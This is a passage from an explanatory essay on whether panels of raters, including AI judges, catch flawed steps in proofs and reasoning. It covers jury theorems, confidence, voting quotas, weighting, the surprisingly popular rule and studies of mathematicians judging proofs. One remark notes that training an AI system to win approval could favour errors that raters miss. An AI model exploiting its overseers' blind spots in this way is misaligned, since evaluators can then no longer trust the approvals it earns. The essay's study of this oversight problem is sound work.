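Unfortunately, Frederick's results suggest that raters who fall for an attractive error feel sure of their answer. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the puzzle, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Those who had missed the difficulty naturally thought the problem was easy. Feldman (2005), in *Condorcet et la mathématique sociale*, quotes a similar remark by Condorcet from around 1774, that in the moral sciences people are more certain the less enlightened they are.

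Koriat (2012) tested how this affects joint decisions in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* Earlier work had found that two people who could talk to each other did better on a visual task than the better of the two alone. Koriat got the same benefit without discussion by pairing people who had worked separately and taking the more confident person's answer to each question. This worked on questions that most participants got right. On questions that most got wrong, the pairs did worse than their better member, because the more confident person was usually wrong.

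Koriat's explanation is that confidence follows consensus, not accuracy. To answer a question, a person thinks of several considerations and chooses the side most of them favour. The larger the share that favours that side, the more confident the person feels. Because people draw on largely the same considerations, an answer that someone gives confidently is usually the popular one.

In a small model of this, each rater recalls five clues about an item, and each clue independently points to the correct verdict with probability 0.4. The rater votes with the majority of the clues and is more confident when more of them agree.

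| Clues that agree with the rater's vote | Share of raters | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 57.6% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 33.6% | 23% |
| 5 of 5 | 8.8% | 12% |

A single rater is right about 32% of the time. A pair that follows its more confident member, and tosses a coin if they are equally confident, is right about 27% of the time. If each clue pointed to the correct verdict with probability 0.6 instead, the single rater would be right 68% of the time, the pair 73%, and the most confident raters 88%. Raters cannot tell from their own experience which case they are in, because five clues that agree feel the same whether they are right or wrong.

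Condorcet's reversal already applies within each rater, whose clues act as a small jury in which each member is right with probability 0.4. A rater who thought longer and drew more clues from the same stock would become more confident and more often wrong. Weighting votes by confidence would then strengthen the error further.

The same reasoning applies to a vote's margin. At the acceptance rates Evans and colleagues found, a panel of 101 would approve an invalid argument with a believable conclusion by about 72 to 29, and a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion by only about 57 to 44. A developer who required two-thirds approval as a precaution would usually pass the invalid argument and reject the valid one.

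Wide margins are still useful when raters share mistakes. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are sound and draw 90% approval. Another 15 contain errors that a fair number of raters see, and these draw 60% approval. The last five contain errors so attractive that they also draw 90% approval. If a very large panel passes only items with more than 80% approval, it passes 85 items, of which five are flawed. Requiring the wide margin has lowered the share of flawed items from 20% to about 6%. Adding more raters can't lower it further, because the sound items and the five flawed ones have the same approval rate, and a larger panel only measures that rate more precisely. A developer who treats near-unanimous approval as near-certainty would therefore be wrong about those five items.

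### Whether the examples are a fair sample

An obvious objection to all this evidence is that psychologists chose the bat-and-ball puzzle because people get it wrong, and the right choice of questions can make almost anyone look foolish. For example, many people will say that New York is further north than Rome because it has colder winters. Rome is actually further north, but judging latitude by climate works well for most pairs of cities.

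Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) tested this objection in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. They drew a random sample of large West German cities and asked people which city in each pair had more inhabitants. People were right 71.7% of the time, and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a set of hand-picked general-knowledge questions, the same people were right only 52.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 66.7%. The overconfidence that psychologists had taken for a general human failing appeared only with the hand-picked questions. Juslin (1994) reached a similar result in *The Overconfidence Phenomenon as a Consequence of Informal Experimenter-Guided Selection of Almanac Items*.

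The objection is a serious one against applying results from puzzles directly to panels of raters, and it also applies to belief bias. Evans and colleagues made valid and invalid arguments equally common, but outside the laboratory an argument for a believable conclusion may well be valid most of the time. If 95% of such arguments were valid, a student with the acceptance rates above would judge 86% of them correctly. Trusting a believable conclusion would then be a reasonable habit, and it would have led people to make errors in the laboratory because the experiment removed the conditions in which it works.

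Even so, a fair sample of questions restores average accuracy but not the ability to detect flaws. In the same example, a large panel would approve every argument, score 95%, and miss all the invalid ones. Random sampling makes misleading items as rare as they are in the world, but it doesn't make people better at judging them.

How much this matters depends on which population the sample should represent. Gigerenzer and colleagues sampled from all pairs of large cities because that was the environment their participants had learned about. For raters, the corresponding environment is the set of items they receive, which may not resemble reasoning in general for two reasons. Developers are likely to send a panel the items they could not settle with simpler checks. Anyone who rereads their own proof will also remove the errors that are easy to see and leave those that look right.

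Filtering of this kind can push detection below one half without any intention to deceive. Recall the raters who caught arithmetic slips with probability 0.9 and missing cases with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.6 when the two kinds of flaw were equally common. Now let one such rater screen a set of proofs before the panel sees them, and remove those in which the rater finds an error. A tenth of the slips survive, along with seven tenths of the missing cases, so missing cases make up 87.5% of the remaining errors. The average detection rate for the panel is

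$$0.125\times0.9+0.875\times0.3=0.375.$$

The raters on the panel are as good as before and would still score 0.6 on the original proofs. Training a system to win approval could filter errors in the same direction, with far more attempts.

To answer Gigerenzer and Juslin, the pessimist therefore needs evidence that the items reaching raters are an unfair sample of this kind. Puzzles and errors planted in proofs can't provide it, because researchers chose them. A proper test would draw items at random from those that raters actually receive, and identify the flawed ones by a method that doesn't share the raters' weaknesses, such as a formal proof checker or a long expert review. Many raters would then judge each flawed item separately. If a substantial share of those items were rejected by fewer than half of the raters, Condorcet's warning would apply to the panel, even if its members scored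 well on a fair sample of all reasoning.

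## The view that the votes are informative but the majority rule is wrong

Suppose researchers ran such a test and found that most flawed items were rejected by fewer than half of the raters. A majority would usually approve those items, but the votes could still help distinguish them from sound ones. If 40% of raters reject flawed steps and only 15% reject sound ones, 38 rejections from a panel of 101 are a strong sign that a step is flawed. Majority rule would approve that step just as it would approve a step with five rejections.

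People who hold this third view think the competence condition is stricter than necessary. Raters only need to reject flawed items more often than sound ones, even if they reject flawed items half the time or less. The developer can then set the quota (the share of rejections at which the panel rejects an item) somewhere other than one half.

### Choosing the quota

Take $n$ independent raters who all have detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, with $d>f$. If $k$ of them reject an item, that count is more probable for a flawed item than for a sound one by the factor

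$$\frac{d^k(1-d)^{n-k}}{f^k(1-f)^{n-k}}.$$

If flawed and sound items are equally common and both mistakes cost the same, the panel makes the fewest costly mistakes by rejecting whenever this factor exceeds 1. Taking logarithms and solving for $k/n$ gives the best quota:

$$q^*=\ln\frac{1-f}{1-d}\;\Big/\;\ln\frac{d(1-f)}{f(1-d)}.$$

For $f=0.15$ and $d=0.40$, this is $0.348/1.329$, or about 26%. (A study of how well people notice flawed steps, described in the next section, measured similar rates.) A panel of 101 should therefore reject a step once 27 raters do.

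| Raters | Flawed steps approved by majority | Sound steps rejected by majority | Rejections needed at best quota | Flawed steps approved at that quota | Sound steps rejected at that quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 0.3% | 3 | 12% | 22% |
| 31 | 87% | nearly 0% | 9 | 7% | 3% |
| 101 | 98% | nearly 0% | 27 | 0.19% | 0.16% |

The same 101 raters who pass nearly every flaw under majority rule make about one mistake in 570 steps under the lower quota. But this improvement requires a fairly large panel. With 11 raters, the lower quota rejects more than a fifth of the sound steps.

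When flaws are rare or the costs differ, the panel should reject if the factor exceeds $1/T$, where $T$ is, as before, the ratio of flawed to sound items multiplied by the relative cost of passing a flaw. This changes the required number of rejections by the same amount whatever the size of the panel. With $T=0.25$ and the rates above, the requirement rises by about one vote, from three to four in a panel of 11 and from 27 to 28 in a panel of 101.

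A large panel doesn't need exactly the best quota. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that any fixed quota between $f$ and $d$ works in the limit, because the share of rejections settles above the quota for flawed items and below it for sound ones. A quota of one half works only if $f<\tfrac12<d$. The paper credits the general formula for the best rule to Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*. That formula also covers raters of unequal accuracy.

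Marshall and colleagues had animals in mind, such as a herd deciding whether to flee. Their own contribution was to work out how cautious each individual should be and what quota then suits the group. In one simulation, a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a missed threat, so individuals seldom react even to real threats. A large group deciding by majority then never reacts, and is right only in the 30% of cases where there is no threat. With a quota of 3.5%, its accuracy approaches 100%. A developer who penalises raters for mistaken objections could make them similarly reluctant to object, and would then need a lower quota.

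The wrong quota may also change how people vote. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, consider people who share a goal but differ in ability. When a fixed quota decides the outcome, voting by private judgment is rational for all of them only if that quota is the best one. Under majority rule, a rater who expects the others to overlook errors might compensate by objecting to a step that looks fine, and the developer would then not be counting honest verdicts.

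### When items differ and votes share causes

The calculation for 101 raters assumes that every flawed step draws rejections from 40% of raters and every sound step from 15%. Suppose instead that half of the flawed steps draw 70% and the other half 10%. The average is still 40%, but a large panel with a quota of 26% catches only the flawed steps that draw 70%. Lowering the quota to 9% would catch the rest, but the panel would then reject the sound steps as well.

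Sound items also differ in how often raters reject them, and a low quota can reject most of the unusual ones. Suppose raters reject four fifths of the sound steps 10% of the time and the other, unusual fifth 35% of the time, for an average of 15%. If 27 rejections are enough to reject a step, a panel of 101 rejects about 97% of the unusual steps, all of which majority rule would almost certainly have approved. These could be the unfamiliar but valid arguments that a developer most wants to keep.

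In the syllogism experiments of Evans and colleagues, students rejected invalid arguments with believable conclusions less often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones, so no single quota of rejections can reject those invalid arguments and accept the valid ones. However, a developer can usually tell whether a conclusion is believable before counting votes, and can use a different quota for believable and unbelievable conclusions. For believable conclusions, students rejected 11% of valid arguments and 29% of invalid ones, so the best quota is about 19%. For unbelievable conclusions, the rates were 44% and 90%, and the best quota is about 71%. If every argument were rejected at the average rate for its type, a large panel using these two quotas would judge all four types correctly.

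Common causes that a developer can't identify are more of a problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, describe the loss by an effective panel size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. For their ten AI judges, $\bar\rho$ was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, 101 raters with that correlation are worth fewer than five. The formula describes how much the average vote varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority.

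In a fuller model, each item has its own rejection rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a model of this type for juries of AI judges. If the average rejection rates remain 40% for flawed items and 15% for sound ones, and any two raters' verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the best quota for a very large panel is 20%. At that quota, the panel approves 21% of the flawed items and rejects 28% of the sound ones, compared with 67% and 5% under majority rule. If flawed and sound items are equally common, the lower quota reduces the overall error rate from 36% to 25%, but adding more raters will not reduce it further.

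In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that lets a minority of judges reject an item. Fourteen AI models judged feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty student programs, and human experts labelled part of that feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

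This gain is real but much smaller than independent votes would give. If 14 independent judges each caught a quarter of the errors, lowering the requirement from seven rejections to four would raise the panel's detection rate from about 4% to 48%. The actual figures are much closer together, which suggests that the judges mostly caught the same errors and missed the rest.

### Weighting the raters

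With unequal raters, a developer can also count some votes for more than others. The classic result comes from Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. If rater $i$ has competence $p_i$, the best weight for that rater's vote is

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derive the same weights for independent votes on two alternatives that are equally likely beforehand. A rater with a competence of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.2, one with 0.6 gets 0.4, and one who tosses a coin gets 0. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, illustrates the benefit of weighting with two experts of competence 0.9 and three weaker voters of competence 0.6. A simple majority of the five is right about 88% of the time, less often than either expert alone. If each expert's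 vote counts three times as much as a weaker voter's, the group is right about 93% of the time. The weaker voters help by breaking the tie when the experts disagree.

A rater whose competence is below one half gets a negative weight. A competence of 0.3 gives a weight of $-0.85$, which amounts to reversing the vote and treating the rater as someone with a competence of 0.7. As before, reversal suits only a rater who is usually wrong about both flawed and sound items, so it does not suit one who rejects 40% of flawed steps and 15% of sound ones.

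Such a rater needs two weights. A rejection should count $\ln(d/f)$ toward the item being flawed, and an approval should count $\ln\frac{1-f}{1-d}$ toward it being sound. For rates of 0.40 and 0.15, these weights are 0.98 and 0.35, so one rejection counts as much as about 2.8 approvals. When all raters are alike, using these weights is equivalent to the 26% quota. The single log-odds weight would give these raters equal votes, which leaves majority rule unchanged.

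Giving each rater separate weights for approval and rejection also helps the earlier panel of three, where majority rule lowered the chance of catching a subtle flaw from the expert's 95% to 42%. Suppose the expert wrongly rejects 5% of sound items and each of the others 10%. The expert's rejection then has a weight of 2.94, and each of the others' approvals has a weight of 0.18. The expert's rejection outweighs the two approvals combined, so the panel catches the flaw as often as the expert does.

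In practice nobody knows these competences exactly, and people may refuse to take part if their votes count in reverse. Romaniega Sancho deals with both problems. He draws each voter's competence at random from a distribution that represents what one believes about voters before measuring them. As with known competences, the majority is right in the limit of many voters if average competence is above one half and wrong if it is below. If the average is exactly one half, Condorcet's conclusion fails with probability 1, even if some voters are very good.

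He then gives every voter a weight of at least 1 that rises with competence, subject to random error. If the distribution includes some voters above one half and the weights follow competence closely enough, the weighted majority is right in the limit even if most voters are usually wrong. A small amount of extra weight can be enough. In the earlier panel where 30% of the raters were experts, giving each expert 1.5 votes raises the weighted average competence from 0.46 to 0.52. But if a flaw is so well hidden that every rater's detection rate is below one half, no set of positive weights makes a large panel reject it by weighted majority, so the quota has to change.

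### The surprisingly popular answer

Quotas and weights require the developer to know how often raters object to flawed and sound items. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a rule that gets similar information from the raters. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than predicted.

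The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. So the average predicted share of "yes" votes is very high, and the actual share is lower. This makes "no", the correct answer, the surprisingly popular one.

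The same method can work for a flawed step. Suppose raters know that 40% of them reject flawed steps and 15% reject sound ones, and consider both kinds equally likely. A rater who finds an apparent error puts the probability that the step is flawed at $0.40/0.55$, or 73%, and so expects 33% of the panel to reject it. A rater who finds nothing puts the probability at 41% and expects 25% to reject. If the step is flawed, 40% reject it and the average prediction is 28%, so rejection is surprisingly popular. If the step is sound, only 15% reject it and the average prediction is 27%. The developer can use the predictions to set a quota close to the ideal one without measuring detection or false-alarm rates.

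Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The artworks are the closest match to hidden flaws. People reasonably assumed that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, and a majority vote counted that shared assumption once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

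These results probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary set of items. The rule cut errors by 48% on the questions about state capitals, but every one of those questions named the state's most populous city, which tends to mislead people. The researchers had also chosen the general-knowledge questions so that majorities in earlier trials got about half of them wrong, but the improvement on those was only 14%. People's predictions there were mostly close to an even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn a majority.

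The rule also depends on a minority who see the error and realise that others will miss it. Results from Frederick's bat-and-ball puzzle are encouraging, because people who gave the wrong answer expected 92% of people to agree with them, while people who gave the right answer expected only 62% to agree. If everyone answers either 10 cents or 5 cents, the correct answer, 5 cents, is surprisingly popular whenever more than about 17% of people give it.

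Raters' predictions of the vote could be worse for a proof. Suppose 40% of raters find a flaw so obvious that they expect 95% of the panel to reject the step, while the other 60% expect 5% to reject it. The average prediction is 41%, just above the actual 40%, so the panel approves the flawed step. Raters who wrongly believe they have seen something others missed cause the opposite mistake. If 15% object to a sound step and expect only 10% to do so, while the others expect 5%, the objection is surprisingly popular and the panel rejects the step. If nobody notices an error, the rule cannot detect it. Prelec and colleagues accept this last limit, noting that the rule selects the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be misleading.

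### Why votes alone are not enough

All of these methods assume that raters reject flawed items more often than sound ones. If the order is reversed ($d<f$), no ordinary quota helps. In the limit of many votes, a quota above both rates approves everything, one below both rejects everything, and one in between approves the flawed items and rejects the sound ones. Marshall and colleagues set this case aside because such decision-makers could do better by reversing their choices. But a developer would first have to know that the order is reversed, and could not learn this from the votes, however many there were.

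The standard way to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key is a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It treats the status of each item as unknown and looks for the error rates that best explain the whole pattern of votes. Let $s$ be the share of sound items, and let $r_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ rejects an item and 0 otherwise. The probability of a given set of votes on the item is

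$$s\prod_i f_i^{\,r_i}(1-f_i)^{1-r_i}+(1-s)\prod_i d_i^{\,r_i}(1-d_i)^{1-r_i}.$$

If we exchange every $f_i$ with $d_i$ and replace $s$ with $1-s$, the two terms change places and the sum stays the same. A panel that rejects 15% of sound and 40% of flawed items, with 80% of the items sound, therefore produces the same distribution of votes as a panel that rejects 40% of sound and 15% of flawed items, with 20% sound. The model can be used to sort the items into two groups, but not to identify which group is flawed. Statisticians call this label switching and usually resolve it by assuming that raters are better than chance, but that assumption is in doubt for hard reasoning.

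Asking raters how confident they are doesn't help. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal reasoners vote two to one for "yes" and report the same confidence, although "yes" is correct for one question and wrong for the other. Only their predictions of other people's votes differ between the two questions.

A developer therefore needs some outside truth. One way to get it is to mix in seeded items, which contain a known, deliberately placed error or are known to be sound. How many verdicts this takes depends on the question. To find out whether majority rule will catch a kind of flaw, the developer must tell a detection rate just below one half from one half. For rates of 0.45 and 0.50, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level that detects the difference 80% of the time needs

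$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.50\times0.50}+0.84\sqrt{0.45\times0.55}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 783$$

independent verdicts on flawed items. If 20 raters judge each seeded flaw and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the verdicts carry less information, and the number rises by a factor of $1+19\times0.2=4.8$. That is about 3,760 verdicts on 188 flaws.

Setting a lower quota takes much less evidence, which is a practical argument for the third view. The developer needs to know only that flawed items draw more rejections than sound ones. If the true rejection rates are 0.40 and 0.15, about 50 independent verdicts on each kind of item are enough for a test of the same strength.

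A small trusted set can also show that majority rule is good enough. Hossain and colleagues trained a procedure to choose among four voting rules, using 100 labelled examples each time. It chose plain majority voting for each of eight sets of factual claims. Jain and colleagues used their labelled feedback to estimate each judge's two error rates and correct the share of items that the judges called valid. This reduced the largest error in that share from 2.8 percentage points under the four-vote veto to 1.2. The correction assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one AI system's output to another's.

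Seeded items have the same weakness. If the errors a developer plants are easier to see than the ones AI systems actually make, the measured detection rate will be too high, and so will the quota based on it. Suppose 40% of raters reject planted errors, 25% reject real errors, and 15% reject sound steps. A panel of 101 raters that needs 27 rejections to reject a step will catch nearly all the planted errors but approve about 60% of the real ones. A 20% quota is safer because it lies between the rejection rate for sound steps and the rate for either kind of error, but a developer would choose it only after suspecting that the planted errors were too easy to see.

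## Do people notice flawed steps in proofs and explanations?

Most of the evidence on how well people catch flawed steps comes from mathematics education. In a typical study, people read short arguments presented as proofs and decide whether each one proves its theorem. Raters of AI reasoning do a similar task. Because many people judge the same argument, these studies also show how often people catch a particular flaw, as well as the average over many flaws.

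Three of these studies used the same four arguments, so their results can be used to compare students with mathematicians. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American students a few weeks into their first proof-writing course. Weber, in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, interviewed eight mathematics professors at an American university. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tested 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in Britain.

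Students had written all four arguments for a take-home test. Each is meant to prove the true statement that if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then $n$ is too. One argument is sound, though clumsy. It supposes that $n$ is not a multiple of 3, so $n$ is $3k+1$ or $3k+2$, and expands both squares to show that each leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. A muddled argument splits the problem into odd and even squares for no clear reason, uses one letter for several different numbers, and never justifies its conclusion. A third skips a step, going straight from $n\cdot n=3x$ to the claim that 3 divides $n$. The last proves the converse. It assumes that $n$ is a multiple of 3, writing $n=3m$, and shows that $n^2$ is too.

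Weber and the Loughborough researchers also used a flawed argument that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of 4. This theorem is true too, but the argument relies on the false claim that every number one more than a multiple of 4 has a prime factor of the same kind. The number 21 is a counterexample, since neither of its prime factors, 3 and 7, is one more than a multiple of 4.

The table shows how many people rejected each argument. For the eight students, it uses their first verdicts, when they could also say they were unsure.

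| Argument | 8 American students | 18 Loughborough students | 8 American professors | 12 Loughborough mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but clumsy | 0 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Muddled | 4 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Missing step | 4 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| Converse | 2 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| False claim about primes | not used | 10 | 8 | 12 |

### Students

The converse argument misled students the most. Only seven of the 18 Loughborough students rejected it, a detection rate of 39%, so a majority passed it. If every student had that detection rate, a panel of 101 would reject the argument only about 1% of the time. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 17% to 64%. The American students also had trouble with the argument. At first, four accepted it, two rejected it and two were unsure. The argument would pass by four votes to two if a developer ignored the undecided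 students, but it would fail if the developer required approval from more than half of the whole panel.

The Loughborough students rejected the sound argument exactly as often as the converse argument, so their votes could not be used to tell which of the two was flawed. They split evenly on the muddled argument, which therefore narrowly missed majority approval, and rejected the argument about primes by ten votes to eight. Their detection rate was 48% across the three arguments with clear mistakes (muddled, converse and primes), and their false-alarm rate on the sound argument was 39%.

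Students in the Seldens' study initially judged proofs somewhat better than chance, though not by enough to make a small panel reliable. Researchers often cite the study as evidence that students do no better than chance. Only 15 of the 32 initial verdicts, or about 46%, were correct, but this counts nine "unsure" responses as failures. Of the 23 definite verdicts, 65% were correct. On the three flawed arguments alone, the students gave ten rejections and eight approvals, so 56% of these verdicts were correct. By the end of the interviews, their accuracy had risen to 81% and a majority rejected each flawed argument. However, they had by then reread the arguments and answered questions from an interviewer who was also their teacher, so the later figure is a poor guide to raters who work alone.

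One student liked the converse argument and felt she could see it better than the others. Its algebra is easy to follow, and most of the students checked the arguments line by line but seldom asked whether an argument started and ended in the right place. Ruiz, Roh and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Students' Beliefs and Knowledge Regarding Mathematical Proof*, found the same difference between novices and more experienced students. They told both groups that every proof was mathematically valid but might not prove the theorem printed above it. Both groups wanted each line to follow from the lines before, but only the eight experienced students also consistently checked that a proof began with the theorem's assumptions and ended with its conclusion. One of the four novices accepted a proof of the converse even though she had noticed its assumption contradicted the theorem's.

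Counting rejections can overstate how many students notice a flaw. Weber reports a 2005 study by Alcock and Weber in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six (46%) rejected it, so a majority passed it. Only two of the six, or 15% of all the students, gave a legitimate mathematical reason. The other four objected to something that was not a real fault, and they might well have rejected a sound proof too. If students who see no real fault reject sound proofs at the same rate, 4 in 11, the false-alarm rate would be about 36%, not far below the 46% detection rate.

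Students can also spend effort on errors that don't matter. In the muddled argument, the American students tried hard to make sense of a garbled line of algebra that Selden and Selden consider irrelevant to whether the proof works. One student spent 15 minutes on the argument and then accepted it, except for what he thought was a minor slip in notation.

Inglis and Alcock describe a 2010 study by Weber in which few successful undergraduates thought that a list of examples could be a valid proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. These students had some idea of what a proof is, but had difficulty checking the deductions. Several older studies found the same difficulty among teachers. Knuth interviewed 16 well-qualified high school teachers in 2002, and many were prepared to accept flawed arguments. In 1989, Martin and Harel found that trainee elementary teachers would accept a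 flawed argument in the traditional two-column layout and reject a valid one in ordinary paragraphs. A shared preference for a certain layout can lead many raters to make the same mistake, which makes their majority unreliable, and AI systems are good at producing conventional layouts.

Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements to see what people looked at as they read. Students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in total reading time, so the students probably didn't miss flaws just because they hurried. Both groups also spent about six minutes looking at formulas. But the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which usually carry the logic of a proof, and moved back and forth more often between neighbouring lines. One would expect this from readers who keep asking why each line follows from the last.

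### Mathematicians

All 20 mathematicians in the two studies rejected the muddled argument, the converse argument and the argument about primes. If mathematicians detected any one of these flaws less than 86% of the time, all 20 would catch it less than 5% of the time. The competence condition therefore almost certainly holds for mathematicians like these on these flaws, and a majority of any size would reject all three arguments. The mathematicians were not misled by the theorems being true, whereas believable conclusions led the students tested by Evans and colleagues to accept most invalid syllogisms.

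These flaws were probably easy for experts to spot. The arguments were only a few lines long, and one of Weber's professors dismissed the converse argument as soon as he saw that it assumed the conclusion. The way the professors handled less obvious claims gives more reason for caution. Weber counted 225 times when a professor read a claim that could reasonably be judged. The professors accepted the claim at once in 122 cases, rejected it in 20, and could not decide in six. In the other 77, they hesitated and then found a reason to accept it.

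| Reason for accepting a claim after hesitating | Occasions |
|---|---|
| A proof of the claim, needing at most minor changes | 15 |
| An informal argument from the properties of the objects | 33 |
| Examples only | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

Most of these checks seem sensible, and in seven of the 19 based on examples, the professor saw why an example worked and why others would too. But six times a professor looked for a counterexample and accepted the claim after failing to find one, and twice a single example was enough. One proof claimed that $3^a+1$ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 whenever $a$ is even. A professor checked this only for $a=2$, where $3^2+1=10$, before moving on.

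That claim is true, but the same check would pass some false ones. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, but not for 40. If an AI system claimed that the formula always gives a prime, raters who tried a few small numbers would all find support for the claim. They could work independently and still make the same mistake, because small numbers are the natural ones to try.

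Time also limited what the professors could check. Weber gave them up to 45 minutes for four longer arguments, and five of the eight reached only the first two. One of the longer arguments was a sound 20-line proof about odd perfect numbers (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors). Four professors accepted it, three could not decide, and one thought it was probably valid but wanted more time. A developer who allowed only "approve" or "reject" would not learn that half of the panel had not finished checking. If undecided raters approved by default, they would also approve a flawed proof of that length.

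The professors' standards also depended on who they thought had written a proof. Six of the eight said they would not check a student's proof in the same way as a mathematician's. Four said they would more readily assume a doubtful claim was wrong if a student had made it, and would work harder to find a justification if the proof was a colleague's. Raters who see an AI system as a capable colleague could similarly supply reasons missing from its text, while raters who see it as a weak student might reject unfamiliar but valid steps. A developer could therefore change the detection rate just by changing what raters believe about the author.

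### Errors and differing standards

Of the 20 mathematicians, 12 rejected the argument with a missing step, seven accepted it and one would not give a verdict. At Loughborough, 58% of the mathematicians rejected it, compared with 78% of the students, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The mathematicians who accepted the argument may have noticed the gap. All eight of Weber's professors knew a standard theorem that fills it: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. They disagreed about whether the student was allowed to use the theorem without saying so. One professor reasoned that the exercise would be pointless for a class that already had this theorem, so the student could not assume it and the proof was invalid. Another said the verdict depended on what the student knew at that point in the course.

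The sound argument raised a similar problem. Six of the 20 mathematicians rejected it, which is a surprisingly high false-alarm rate for experts, though these rejections would be justified on a stricter view of what a proof must explain. One of Weber's professors objected to the awkward presentation of its opening lines, and a Loughborough mathematician complained that most of the ingredients were there but not in the right order.

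Inglis and Alcock also used an argument from calculus, which derives the integral of $1/x$ from the integral of $x^k$ by letting $k$ approach $-1$. It takes several facts about limits and the number $e$ for granted. Six of the 12 mathematicians accepted the argument, as did 11 of the 18 students. One mathematician who explained their doubts thought the argument was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions. Another believed it would work but could not tell how the author was defining logarithms.

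Such a split could arise because some mathematicians saw a problem that others missed, or because they all saw much the same thing and disagreed about whether it mattered. If the approvers had only missed the problem, pointing it out should change their minds. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, tested this with 109 research mathematicians and one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who had accepted the proof usually kept to their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The researchers conclude that mathematicians today do not share a single standard of validity.

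This is good but not conclusive evidence for differing standards. People often defend a verdict they have already given, so a mathematician who missed the problem might have decided afterwards that it was unimportant. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which could reflect a more relaxed standard or less practice in spotting the fault.

Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This is the reverse of the bat-and-ball puzzle, where the people who got it wrong were the ones who thought it was easy. Perhaps someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a definite fault, while someone who accepts it can only report finding nothing serious. Giving more weight to confident votes would push a panel toward rejecting this argument. Whether that is an improvement depends on the standard the developer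 wants.

Mathematicians largely agree about typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they realised that many of their colleagues might not share their view. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. A majority would therefore accept such proofs, with few false alarms. But this agreement does not show how often the same mathematicians would catch a flawed proof.

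Mathematicians also seem to agree broadly on what a proof is. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) asked judges to compare written explanations of what mathematicians mean by "proof", and the judges broadly agreed on what an explanation should say. The disputes in the other studies were mostly about how to apply this shared idea to one piece of writing, especially how much an author may leave unsaid.

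The distinction matters for majority approval because measuring raters' competence requires a correct verdict, and when standards differ, there may be no agreed one. The result can then depend on whom the developer recruits. Suppose 70% of pure mathematicians and 40% of applied mathematicians would reject a certain argument. A large panel with equal numbers of each would reject it, with 55% against, but one with three applied mathematicians for every pure one would approve it, with 47.5% against. Neither panel has necessarily made a mistake. A developer can avoid this by telling raters which facts an author may use without proof and how much detail a step needs. Any remaining disagreement is then more likely to come from real errors.

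### Omissions and contradictions in AI explanations

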